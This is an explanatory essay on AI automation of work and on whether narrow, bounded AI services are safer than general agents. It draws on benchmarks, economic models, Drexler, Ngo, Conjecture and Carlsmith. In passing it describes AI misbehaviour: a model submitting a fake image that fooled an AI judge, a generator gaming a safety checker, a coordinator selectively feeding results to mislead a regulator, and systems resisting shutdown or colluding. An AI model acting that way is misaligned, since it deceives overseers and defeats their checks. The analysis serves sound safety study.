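Suppose paying a supplier takes ten steps and a system does each step correctly 95% of the time. If one mistake spoils the payment, the system will get the whole job right about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). At 99% per step, that rises to about 90%. To reach 95% for the whole job, it would need about 99.5% on each step.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that nobody corrects them. Both assumptions can fail in ways that help the firm. If the system makes all its mistakes on the same 5% of invoices, perhaps because one supplier uses an odd layout, the other 95% go through without errors. If a clerk checks each step and fixes four out of five errors, accuracy per step rises from 95% to 99%, but the firm still needs the clerk.

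Economists call this O-ring production, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Imas's *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* traces the idea to a 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer. If a product is worthless unless every step goes well, its value depends on the qualities of the steps multiplied together. Small differences in accuracy therefore lead to large differences in output. In the ten-step example, raising accuracy by four percentage points per step produces 50% more correct payments.

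*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks, and whose output is the product of the quality of each task. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend the freed time on the others and do them better.

For example, suppose a clerk matches invoices with quality 0.9 and settles disputes, which she rushes, with quality 0.6. The product is 0.54. If a machine takes over the invoices at a slightly lower quality of 0.85, and the clerk then has time to settle disputes at 0.8, the product rises to 0.68. The firm gains, and the clerk's remaining task is worth more than before.

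Gans and Goldfarb conclude that judging automation one task at a time is misleading, because automating one task changes the benefit of automating the next. They also show that workers' income can rise while automation is only partial. If a job's tasks depend on one another in this way, forecasts that add up the share of tasks AI can do will exaggerate how many people lose their jobs.

Handovers between people and machines also affect which tasks are worth automating. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps, in which AI can run several neighbouring steps as an unbroken chain. In this model, the usual advice to give each step to whoever is relatively better at it can fail. A firm might, for instance, leave a step to AI that a person would do better, because using the person would interrupt an otherwise automatic process.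 Gains from better AI are also uneven, since a small improvement could be enough to join two chains and remove the person between them.

The leftover 20% of the five clerks' work may therefore be harder to shrink than its size suggests. If the firm keeps one clerk and every disputed bill waits for her, she sets the pace for the whole department. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (*Enhancing Worker Productivity Without Automating Tasks*, 2026) find in their own model that productivity is especially sensitive to such thinly staffed tasks.

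### Single tasks

Most of the evidence on how much work AI can do comes from benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks that researchers give to different models. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, tests models on the sort of task that office workers do in a day or so. It covers 44 occupations done mostly on a computer, from the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience wrote the 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request and a product to deliver, such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck, and most also have reference files.

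For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared an AI system's work with a professional's, without being told which was which. Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the 2025 models the researchers tested, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. That figure is a year old, and newer models would very probably do better.

The researchers also estimated how much time a firm would save. GPT-5 was 90 times faster than a professional, who took 404 minutes on average. But an expert needed 109 minutes to review GPT-5's result, which beat the professional's only 39% of the time. If the expert redoes the task in the other 61% of cases, the average task takes 4 minutes for the model, 109 for the review and 246 for redoing the work. The total is about 360 minutes, which saves only about a tenth of the professional's time.

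This estimate is probably too pessimistic for everyday work. Experts most often rated GPT-5's losing products as acceptable but worse than the professional's, and many firms would use them as they are. But the experts judged about 3% of the losing products catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, and the estimate leaves out the cost of such mistakes.

GDPval measures performance on tasks where the request spells out everything the worker needs to know. It excludes work that involves talking to other people, using a company's own software or relying heavily on unwritten knowledge. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the context. An accounts clerk has to work out the context whenever an invoice doesn't match a delivery note.

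METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that models can complete. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and has models attempt the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives GPT-4, from 2023, a horizon of about three and a half minutes. By May 2026, METR had estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which is about the longest horizon that METR's current tasks can measure reliably.

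A model with a 16-hour horizon would fail at half of all 16-hour tasks, so a firm could not leave it alone for two working days. The chained-steps calculation gives a rough idea of which tasks the firm could rely on it for. If errors occurred at a constant rate, the model would complete tasks of about 70 minutes 95% of the time and tasks of about 14 minutes 99% of the time. Real errors are less regular, so these figures are only an illustration.

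Task length also predicts difficulty poorly outside software. In GDPval, models did best on tasks of under two hours and worse as tasks got longer, as METR's method assumes. But the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* found no such decline on a benchmark of freelance projects. Models could finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, yet they failed at transcribing music, which a skilled musician does quickly. We therefore can't infer much from METR's horizons about when a model could take over a month of a clerk's work.

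### Whole projects

The freelance benchmark is closer to a job than either of those tests. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 240 complete projects, such as an animated advertisement or an architect's floor plan, mostly from freelancers who had already done them for clients. The projects took the professionals a mean of 28.9 hours and a median of 11.5. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files, and three evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least as good as the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

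In October 2025, the best agent achieved an automation rate of 2.5%. Evaluators judged 46% of the agents' submissions to be of poor quality and found parts missing from 36%. In one typical failure, an agent submitted an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. In July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%. The improvement reflects both better models and better set-ups, including more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project and a second agent that criticised the first one's drafts.

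GDPval and the freelance projects test different kinds of work, so the gap between GDPval's 47.6% and these lower rates doesn't establish that AI can do tasks but not jobs. Many of the freelance projects involve three-dimensional models, video or sound, and agents often failed because they could not check visual work properly. Accounts clerks do little work of this kind. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, which covers long professional workflows with verifiable outcomes in 55 sub-industries, gives a higher figure for newer models. Its best agent, running Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, passes 45.9% of 122 tasks, and GPT-6 Astra passes 42.6%.

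Even a perfect score on the Remote Labor Index would not cover important parts of most jobs, because Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that require talking to the client or working in a team. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect AI systems to become more useful as their scores on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index rise. But they think the tasks are too well defined and self-contained for high scores to mean that AI can automate whole professions.

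Checking the work is also hard to automate. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the freelance projects and adjusted it until it agreed with human evaluators about older models. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the human evaluators passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator instead of a view of its own crude 3D model. To discover this, the judge would have had to open the 3D model in the right program, which current agents do unreliably. A firm that replaced its clerk with an agent and the clerk's supervisor with an AI judge could miss similar faults in its accounts.

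### More code, but not much more software

Benchmarks cannot show what happens when people use AI at work for months. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 software developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Using records of when these developers used AI tools, they compared how the developers' output changed after adoption with how similar developers' output changed.

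The first AI tools suggested how to finish a line of code. Later ones edited code in conversation with the programmer, and the latest ones work largely on their own. The number of "commits" (saved sets of changes to the code) rose with each generation, by a cumulative 40%, 140% and 180%. But the increase shrank at each stage toward a finished product. Demirer and colleagues report that the 180% gain in commits came with only 50% more projects and 30% more releases. In four large app marketplaces, they found moderately more new apps but no increase in total app use.

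They attribute this to people still having to do the other stages, which slowed everything down. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This measures how easily one can replace the other. At zero, the two would be useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, while at a high value a firm could readily swap one for the other.

Economists' standard formula for combining two inputs shows how restrictive 0.25 is. Suppose that coding and the remaining human work count equally at the start. If AI raises the amount of coding by 180% and the human work stays the same, total output rises by about 24%:

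(½ × 2.8⁻³ + ½ × 1⁻³)^(−1/3) ≈ 1.24

The exponent is (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25 = −3, where 0.25 is the elasticity. Even an unlimited amount of coding would raise output by only 26%. The equal shares are an assumption, so the closeness to the observed 30% may be partly luck. But the formula shows why a huge gain in one task can have a modest effect on the final product.

The study is limited as evidence about replacing workers, because developers who adopt AI early may differ from others in ways the matching misses, and companies may need more time to reorganise. It also counts releases without measuring their quality, so better software would not show up. Still, the results come from actual work, and they suggest that automating the largest task in a job may fall far short of automating the job. In the accounts department, matching invoices ten times faster would not close the books any sooner if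 three disputes still had to be resolved first.

### What the results leave open about narrow systems

All the benchmarks tested general-purpose models, and current coding agents run on such models too, so the results do not show how much work narrow systems could do. A narrow system would fail nearly all of the Remote Labor Index, however good it was at its own task, because the index is designed to cover many kinds of work. Its score would be a poor measure of its value to a firm with only one kind of work to do.

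A narrow system might also be more accurate than a general one at routine steps, which would matter a great deal in a long chain of them. A more informative trial would install narrow systems without general models in real accounts departments and count the hours that people still had to work after a year. It would have to last long enough for the job to change, perhaps through a new tax or supplier.

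The length of the trial matters because workers can move to new jobs. Mazeika and colleagues point out that electronic calculators replaced the people who did sums for a living, but could not take over their next jobs. They argue that an AI able to do all current remote work would probably have general skills that let it take over new jobs as they arose. With narrow systems, as with calculators, people would keep doing each new task until a developer built a system for it. Replacement would be slower and less complete, but displaced workers would have other work to move into.

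## Whether many bounded systems can do the work of a general one

Replacing workers with narrow systems is slow because somebody has to build a system for each new task. But AI might take over that work too. If a new tax on packaging were introduced, the accounts department could describe it to a development system, which would build and test a program to file the returns. The firm would get a system for each task it met, and none of these systems would have to be general.

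Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, imagines an economy in which many bounded systems do the work, a model he calls Comprehensive AI Services. A service is a job that a system does for a person or another system, such as recognising speech or searching the internet. The services are comprehensive once they cover practically everything people can do, including developing new services. Together they would then be general, in the way that a hospital can treat almost any illness although no single doctor there can.

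### How services produce new services

Drexler supposes that advances in AI will let people automate all human tasks, piece by piece. Those tasks include AI research and development, so AI will gradually automate that too, and each improvement will speed up the next. When he wrote, programs were already searching for better neural network designs and training methods, though people still had to define what the programs searched through.

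Drexler divides development into tasks that separate services could do. For the packaging tax program, one service would interpret the accountant's request and ask about anything unclear. Others would suggest a design, build the program and test it on sample returns. After installation, further services would monitor the program, gather users' complaints and prepare upgrades. In this model, services build better services, and no system has to modify itself. Many accounts of rapid AI progress instead describe an agent that rewrites itself to become more intelligent.

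This argument assumes that AI will be able to do most human work, so it can't be used to show that. It is about what form such AI needs to take. If Drexler is right, people could get everything they would want from a general agent without building one.

Drexler's main example of a single service is translation. A translation system takes in a text and returns it in another language. To do this well it may need to know a great deal, such as geology for a geology textbook and psychology for a novel. Drexler thinks such a system could have superhuman knowledge of the world and still do nothing except translate. It would have only one skill and meet only one kind of situation, but it would lack the protection that an accounts system trained only on invoices gets from having no information about people.

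### Why the parts might stay controllable

A superhuman translation system would know a lot about people, so Drexler needs other reasons to trust it. His main reason is that its task is bounded. An agent that pursues an open-ended goal in the distant future has reasons to protect itself, acquire resources and avoid correction. Doing these things would not improve the score of a system that developers judge on each document separately. If they also train it to be efficient, any computation it uses for something other than the current document will lower its score.

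Drexler also separates development from use. A maker of self-driving cars can collect experience from its whole fleet, millions of miles a day, train an improved driving system on it centrally, and test that system before installing it. The system in each car does not change between upgrades. If the accounts system worked the same way, it would not pick up unwanted skills from suppliers' emails, because the installed version would not be learning from them.

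Even if developers can't understand what happens inside a service, they can choose its training data, its computing power and which other services it can exchange messages with. They can also have several services compete or check one another's work. Drexler argues that collusion between such systems is fragile and easy to disrupt. He also suggests training models on books, news and law to predict what people would approve of, and using those predictions to guide other services. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep The Future Human* also supports composite systems.

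The argument from bounded tasks is strong for translation because a reader can judge the quality from the document itself. It is weaker for a service whose results take years to appear, such as advice on which drugs to develop. Rewarding an AI adviser for each day's output will miss what the company wants, but rewarding it for results ten years later will give it the long horizon that Drexler wants to avoid.

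Drexler accepts that an economy of services could empower bad actors and make dangerous general agents easier to build. He calls for more study of when a collection of services might start to behave like an agent.

### Work that is hard to divide

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), Richard Ngo objects to Drexler's model but is broadly sympathetic to one of its main predictions, that AI services will be able to replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone builds a single system that outperforms people at nearly everything. For example, he suggests that a system might learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace them in most cases, without understanding the law as they do. That would support the premise that less general systems can replace human work, at least until such a single system exists.

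However, Ngo thinks the model faces a dilemma, because more powerful services are harder to make safe and weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

He gives writing his own comments as an example of work that is hard to divide. For most of the time, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which came from conversations and reading, drew on broad background knowledge and changed as he wrote. He doesn't see how one service could understand the ideas while another wrote the essay.

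Ngo accepts that a general system might have specialised parts, but he objects to requiring that people specify, or at least understand, what each part does and what it passes to the others. He expects systems that learn their own internal divisions to outperform those with divisions designed by people, as had already happened on simpler tasks. But if developers drop the requirement that each service has a known task, the idea of services becomes empty, because the lobes of a human brain would also count as services, and together they make up the sort of agent that worries safety researchers.

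He adds that many services would need the same abilities, so merging them would be more efficient. The merged system would be even more useful if it could learn new tasks quickly, as in the generalisation-based approach he described a year later, but it would then no longer be a bounded service.

Organisations already divide much of their work along lines that people understand, which partly answers Ngo's objection. Invoices, purchase orders and ledger entries are standard ways for one employee to pass information to another, who doesn't need to know how it was produced. The objection is stronger for work that one person does mostly in their head, such as forming a legal strategy. It is also about whether a set of services can compete, so even if Ngo is right, the services might be good enough to run an accounts department. The firm would then have to decide whether the extra control was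 worth the lost efficiency.

### The coordinator in a drug-discovery pipeline

A person or a system also has to assign the work and combine the results. Drexler expects some services to specialise in coordinating others. Ngo replies that combining services to handle new tasks requires a broad understanding of the world, so the coordinator may have to be general even if the other services are not.

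Suppose a company looks for a drug using five narrow services:

1. A target finder uses genetic data to rank the proteins most likely to cause the disease.
2. A structure predictor, such as AlphaFold, works out the shape of the chosen protein.
3. A molecule generator proposes molecules that should attach to the protein.
4. A safety predictor estimates which of them would be poisonous.
5. A synthesis planner lists the steps for making those that remain.

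A laboratory then makes the molecules and tests them on cells.

While everything goes well, a short conventional program can coordinate the services by passing each one's output to the next. It can also follow a few rules, such as requesting another thousand molecules from the generator if fewer than ten pass the safety check. This requires no knowledge of biology.

Suppose the laboratory tests ten molecules and none works. The predicted shape may have been wrong, the safety predictor may have rejected the best candidates, or the cells may have been contaminated. Every service may also have done its job well but the protein does not cause the disease, in which case the company should choose another protein or give up. Each explanation calls for a different next step, and none of the five services can choose between the explanations because each deals with only one stage.

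That choice falls to the project leader, whether a person or an AI system. The leader has to know some biology, the typical errors of each service, what the laboratory can do and how much another round would cost. The leader also has to handle situations without a close precedent and learn from failed rounds. Of the senses of generality distinguished earlier, the leader needs broad knowledge, an ability to learn and competence in a wide range of situations, and can do without only a wide range of practical skills, since the services supply those. Unfortunately, breadth of skill is probably the sense that matters least for safety.

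The comparison with a hospital makes Drexler's model look easier to achieve than it is, because doctors are general learners despite their specialized skills and can notice when a patient has come to the wrong department.

The company could keep a human project leader. Suppose that in each round the services take two days, the laboratory takes twenty, and the leader takes three to decide what to do next. A round then lasts 25 days, and replacing the leader with an AI that decides instantly would shorten it by only 12%. But if robots cut the laboratory work to one day, a round would last six days, and replacing the leader would halve it. Human coordination takes up a small share of the total time when another step is slow, but the pressure to remove it grows as the rest of the process speeds up.

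Ngo predicts that companies will similarly have no reason to keep a chief executive once that person can no longer improve on one AI system's strategic advice or the way another carries it out. The narrow systems may then merge into one that makes decisions and acts on them, perhaps with an unlimited goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats. However, Drexler argues in his report that competition gives companies little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI. The drug company's figures suggest that the strength of this incentive depends on how often such decisions come up and how much they delay everything else.

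The company could also divide the coordinator's job between several services. One could propose explanations for the failed tests, a second could look for flaws in those explanations, and a third could estimate the cost of each possible next step. Ngo guesses that Drexler would give this reply, and says their real disagreement would then be whether a divided coordinator could compete with a unified one. The company could test this on old drug programmes by giving both kinds of coordinator the records up to a failed round and checking which one identifies the true cause more often.

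The obvious choice today is a general-purpose language model. The company would then have a general model with five powerful tools, and would need to align that model much as it would without the tools. The narrow services would still make the model easier to supervise, because its requests would have to go through channels that people can read and restrict.

### Good parts, bad whole

Even if each service is reliable, the combination might not be. Suppose the molecule generator proposes 10,000 molecules, of which only 100 are safe, and the safety predictor correctly classifies 98% of the safe molecules and 98% of the poisonous ones. It will pass 98 of the safe molecules, but also 198 of the 9,900 poisonous ones. About two-thirds of the molecules that pass are therefore poisonous, even though the predictor is as accurate as its developers promised.

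Training the two services together could make this worse. If developers reward the generator whenever a molecule passes the safety check, it may learn to propose the poisonous molecules that the predictor wrongly labels safe. Neither service has a harmful goal, and each would look fine when tested alone. Someone therefore has to test the whole pipeline, and might have to test it again after a small change to any part.

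The combination can also be misaligned in a stricter sense. Suppose the coordinator is an AI system that developers trained to get drugs approved, and one of its services writes reports on the test results it receives. The coordinator could send that service only the favourable results. The report would be accurate about those results, but it would mislead the regulator. As Ngo points out, a coordinator with goals of its own could use the other services to achieve them.

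Drexler's idea of having services check one another would help here. A separate service could compare the report with the laboratory's full list of tests, as long as it got the list directly from the laboratory and not through the coordinator. People can at least inspect that sort of connection, whereas they mostly can't inspect how a single large network makes its decisions.

A checker adds little if it tends to make the same errors as the system it checks. Two checkers that each miss 10% of false reports will together miss only 1% if their errors are independent, but 10% if they miss the same reports. An AI checker can also be worse at the job than a person, as the Center for AI Safety found with its AI judge of freelance projects.

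### What language models changed

Drexler published his report shortly before OpenAI announced GPT-2. He expected developers to build broad capabilities mainly by combining more specialised ones. Since then, developers have commonly started with one general-purpose model, often called a foundation model, and adapted it to particular services.

A society that wanted to automate most work would be unlikely to train a new system for each task, largely because of cost. Suppose, using invented figures, that a dedicated system costs $10 million to build from scratch, while a general model costs $1 billion plus $100,000 to adapt to each task. For ten tasks, the dedicated systems would cost $100 million and the general model $1,001 million. For a thousand tasks, the dedicated systems would cost $10 billion and the general model only $1.1 billion.

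Drexler's framework has held up better than his forecast. People do use AI as a collection of services, and a general model makes those services easy to create. A developer can produce a translation service or a bookkeeping assistant with some instructions and a little extra training. But the model inside such a service is still general, so the service may be limited only in what its users ask it to do, and turning the model into an agent would take little work. Services built on the same model may also share its faults, which makes a service that checks another more likely to miss the other's errors.

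Running costs can favour specialisation again, because using a very large model for a simple, repetitive job is wasteful. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) argues that many agents repeat a few specialised tasks with little variation, and that small models are powerful enough for many of these steps, better suited to them and cheaper. Where an agent needs general conversational ability, the paper recommends combining several different models. This is close to the arrangement in the drug company, where a general model calls on more limited ones.

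*Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey, defines small models as those with roughly 1 to 12 billion parameters (adjustable weights). It focuses on the abilities that matter most inside an agent, including calling other software correctly, producing output in a fixed format, handling code and data, and following settings such as when to stop. An accounts department could use a model with these abilities to extract the details from an invoice and enter them in the ledger. But these are a worker's abilities, and they would not be enough to find out why ten molecules had failed.

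Small models are also not necessarily narrow. A small language model trained on general text covers a similar range of subjects to a large one, including chemistry, fraud and office politics, but with less knowledge and capability. To get a narrow system, developers would have to restrict what it learned, and saving money gives them no particular reason to do that.

At an industry conference in 2026, according to Newcomer's *13 Videos from CVAI*, Guillermo Rauch of the software company Vercel said that companies were mixing small, large and fine-tuned models to cut costs. The investor Byron Deeter said that most customers of the big AI developers use different models for different tasks. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, argued that it would be safer to have many moderately capable models doing work such as insurance claims and accounting, because no single company or person could do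 outsized harm. He has a commercial interest in this view, since his new company, River AI, helps businesses train and run their own models. His argument also concerns the concentration of power, not whether each model would be easier to align.

### Cognitive Emulation

If one component has to be general, it might be possible to build it so that people can understand how it reasons. Conjecture, an AI start-up in London, proposed something like this in February 2023 under the name Cognitive Emulation. The company wants AI systems to reason as people do. For example, a chess program would play well for the same reasons a good human player does.

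A strong human player considers a limited number of moves, guided by ideas such as an exposed king or a weak pawn. She can explain most of her choices and tends to overlook what other people overlook. A conventional chess engine examines an enormous number of positions and may choose a move that no grandmaster can explain. If a program played as people do, a coach who watched it could make a fair guess at which positions it would misplay. Conjecture hopes that people could similarly predict the limits of AI systems in other kinds of work. It wants to copy the steps of human thought, whether in neural networks or ordinary code.

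Conjecture made the proposal because developers can predict so little about large language models. It notes that people discovered many of GPT-3's abilities only long after its release. It calls computation that works for reasons nobody understands "Magic", and wants developers to use as little of it as possible and keep track of where they use it. They could then keep a system within the human range of ability, which existing laws and institutions have long dealt with. By Conjecture's test, an organisation should be able to replace any of its people with such systems without drastically changing how it behaves.

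Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023) proposes that developers build libraries of human-level routines, supported by models trained for specific tasks. They would use large language models sparingly and avoid autonomous agents. A "meta-system" that includes a person would build a module for any task that people can do. The result would be a general system of people, AI and ordinary software. This resembles Drexler's economy of services, with a person helping to coordinate it and a requirement that the parts reason in ways people can follow.

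### Is a human-like reasoner general?

How general a system modeled on human workers is depends on what developers copy. A program that reproduces the steps an experienced clerk uses to match invoices is narrow, even if its reasoning is humanlike. The clerk is general because she was able to learn those steps and can learn different ones next year. A system that copied her ability to learn would be about as general as a person.

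Conjecture's replacement test seems to require the more general kind of system. If a firm replaced its clerk with a system that could not learn about the packaging tax, it would have to change how it worked as soon as the tax arrived. Conjecture also wants its systems to be "retargetable", meaning that users can assign them many different problems, as employers do with workers. The modules might be narrow, but the complete system would have broad skills and would either learn new tasks or build modules for them.

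Cognitive Emulation is therefore only partly an example of a less general system. It mainly gives up superhuman capability and the faster development that comes from training large models nobody understands. Conjecture acknowledges that this is a slower path to general AI. A firm that adopted it would rely for safety more on the system's predictability and human-level limits than on its narrowness.

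Those limits are less reassuring for software than for people. A firm can copy a program a thousand times and run it day and night, so a department of human-level systems could do things that no human department could. Laws and institutions also work partly because people get tired, fear prison and need their colleagues' cooperation. One reader of Conjecture's post objected that people have not learned to build safe organisations even out of humans. Conjecture hopes its proposal will shift the main danger from misalignment to misuse, but says it would not prevent harm by malicious or negligent users.

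### Would human-like motives be safer?

A system could reason like a person without wanting what a person wants. Conjecture mainly wants the human-like reasoning and expects that developers can largely leave out emotions, values and desires. But if they succeed, people's experience of one another becomes weaker evidence that the system will be safe. Most clerks, for example, don't steal from their employers, probably more because of conscience and fear of punishment than because of how they reason about invoices.

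If an AI system acquires the motives along with the reasoning, it may also resist being shut down or retrained to change its values, and developers want it to accept both. Carlsmith observes in the eighth essay of his series on the alignment problem that people generally resist the human equivalents, being killed or brainwashed.

Carlsmith's essay responds to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AI systems trained with current methods will have a tangle of strange, inhuman drives, which will lead to catastrophe once the systems are powerful enough. Carlsmith finds it plausible that the drives will be strange, but he thinks they would have to be exactly right only if people built an AI to pursue its own long-term goals as hard as it could. He wants developers to build systems that follow instructions safely, which allows more room for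 error.

Such a system would mainly need to reject dangerous options, such as resisting shutdown, whenever they came up. Carlsmith compares it to a person who refuses to lie now even if refusing means they will tell five lies later, though the system's reasons for refusing could be quite unlike a person's. He also compares it to image-recognition models, which fail on some deliberately altered pictures that would not fool a human but can still be reliable enough for real use.

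He acknowledges that people will find it harder to predict how strange motives apply in a new situation. He says it would be extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human systems with such motives to refuse power, and if anyone has to try it, he wants to move away from it quickly. But human-like principles can fail too. A system that wants to make money and refuses to lie might make money in a harmful way that involves no lies.

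On this view, human-likeness is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety, and it helps mainly by making behaviour easier to predict. Ordinary language models may already have some of this benefit. Carlsmith points out that they learn human concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early in training, which makes these concepts more likely to shape their motives, though a system can understand honesty without being honest.

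### What Conjecture has built

Conjecture's later work has concentrated on tools for programmers. *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (Leahy and Alfour, 2024) sets out five phases, ending with Cognitive Emulation. By then, Conjecture had released Tactics, a platform that lets programmers call a language model with a single line of code and put the result online as a service. It had also designed CTAC, a programming language for combining such calls, which Leahy and Alfour describe as an early proof of concept. On an undated product page, *Tactics*, Conjecture calls the platform the foundation of Cognitive Emulation and says it is looking for partners.

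These tools are meant to help people combine many small programs and still understand the result. Leahy and Alfour use Voyager, a system in which GPT-4 played the computer game Minecraft, to illustrate the difficulty. GPT-4 played by writing short programs, called skills, instead of controlling the game directly, and it built later skills out of earlier ones. People could read every skill, so they could in principle see exactly what the system had learned to do.

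Voyager began with sensible skills, such as making a chest and mining coal. Later it produced others such as "catchFiveFishSafely" and "mineFiveCoalOresV2". A well-organised library would have one mining skill, with the material and quantity as settings. Leahy and Alfour warn that a library like Voyager's becomes too complicated to manage if it keeps growing this way. An economy of services that build further services could have the same problem on a much larger scale, so that nobody could follow the whole system even though every part was readable.

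Their remedy is to let people review each program before it runs, pause it while it runs and examine the record afterwards. They hope to automate some of this work, but AI reviewers would need to be reliable first.

They also want more control over what the underlying model learns. Ideally, they would train an "empty" language model that had learned patterns of reasoning but no facts, then add only the facts it needed for its job. Conjecture could not afford to do this, so it has been studying how to teach an existing model new facts and predict what else it will infer from them. One aim is to prevent a model from learning human psychology from programmers' comments in code. If this worked, a developer could build a capable component that lacked the knowledge of human psychology needed to plan deception. Leahy and Alfour report significant progress but call the research highly speculative.

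## Why a narrower system might be easier to align

Narrower systems might be easier to align for four reasons. Developers have to specify what they want in fewer situations, and they can test more of the situations the system will meet. A narrow system may also never consider plans that would do serious damage. Lastly, a system that knows less about people may be safer, and Conjecture's attempt to keep human psychology out of a language model makes most sense if this is true.

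None of the four reasons comes from an experiment that varied only a system's range of tasks, so each depends on the argument for it. Some of them also support benefits other than alignment, such as easier control or better evidence about how a system behaves.

### Fewer situations need a goal

To align a system, developers have to convey what they want it to do in every situation where it will act. If an accounts system can only pay an invoice, hold it or pass it to a clerk, a few pages of rules cover most of those situations. For a general agent with access to the firm's email and bank account, developers also have to convey what the firm would want when a supplier threatens to sue or a manager asks for a backdated document. They can't list all such situations in advance, so they have to hope that the agent acts as the firm would in the ones they left out.

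Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, an article from an online encyclopedia that covered AI alignment, applies similar reasoning to much more powerful systems. It compares an AI that carries out limited orders from people with one that pursues long-term goals on its own. Explaining how to cure cancer without killing patients or causing other side effects would be hard, but it might be simpler than explaining everything that people value. The article suggests that this could reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". A limited order also has an end, so once a system has painted one car pink, more effort should gain it nothing. And if the system notices that an order is unclear, it can ask its user about it.

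However, these advantages come from limiting the orders a system is given, so a very general system can have them too. They are more secure in a narrow system because it can do little else.

A single task can also be very hard to specify. El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025), in *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, argue for specialised AI but admit that translation, drafting emails and recommending content are hard to specify. They describe a formal specification as a program that checks whether a given program does the job correctly. They report a conjecture that, for many tasks, even the shortest such checker would exceed a million lines of code. For other tasks, such as moderating content, people disagree about what the checker should accept.

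One proposed remedy is to specify how people will settle the question. Nobody has a complete formula for criminal punishment, for example, but constitutions set out how to change the law. In one AI project, donors, recipients, volunteers and a charity all had a say in how software allocated donated food.

A system that recommends videos is narrow but not easy to align. Having a simple goal matters more than having few tasks, although systems with fewer tasks often have simpler goals.

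### Testing can cover more of the work

If a system fails each test independently with probability p, it will pass n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Passing all n tests is only 5% likely when (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After n tests without a failure, testers can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For 3,000 tests, that is 0.1%.

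Now suppose a general agent faces 100 kinds of situation, such as paying bills, booking flights and editing code. To get the same assurance for each kind, testers need 3,000 tests of each without a failure, or 300,000 in total. If they divide 3,000 tests equally among the kinds, each gets only 30, and passing all 30 shows only that the failure rate for that kind is below about 10%. The agent could still mishandle one in twelve flight bookings while its overall failure rate was below 0.1%.

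Even 300,000 tests might not be enough. If the firm wants to be 95% confident that all 100 rates are below 0.1% at once, it needs about 7,600 tests of each kind, or 760,000 altogether. A single task may also involve two kinds of situation, such as booking a flight and disputing the bill for it, and 100 kinds form 4,950 pairs. At 3,000 tests per pair, testing them all would take almost 15 million tests.

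This calculation assumes that success at one kind of task is no evidence of success at another. That is too pessimistic for a model that reuses its skills. An agent that reads invoices accurately will probably read hotel bills accurately too. But the testers would need a reason to expect success to carry over, and the number of tests is not one.

The tests also have to resemble the real work. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) requires tests of any AI system to include all the important inputs, in proportion to how often they occur. The firm can come close by drawing invoices at random from last year's files. There is no such file for a general agent, because users keep finding new uses for it. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) similarly defines reliability relative to a stated period and stated operating conditions, and distinguishes it from average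 benchmark accuracy.

Self-driving cars show that even a single domain can be too large to test. They only drive, but people expect them to cause extremely few deaths. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated that developers would have to test the cars for hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatal failure to show a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The 3/n rule gives the same figure, since 3 divided by 0.0000000109 deaths per mile is about 275 million. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take more than twelve years to cover that distance. Strictly speaking, they would have to start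 again whenever the developer changed the software.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence of safety before self-driving cars went on sale. An accounts system is easier to test than a self-driving car, partly because it is narrow and partly because a firm can tolerate one wrong payment in a thousand.

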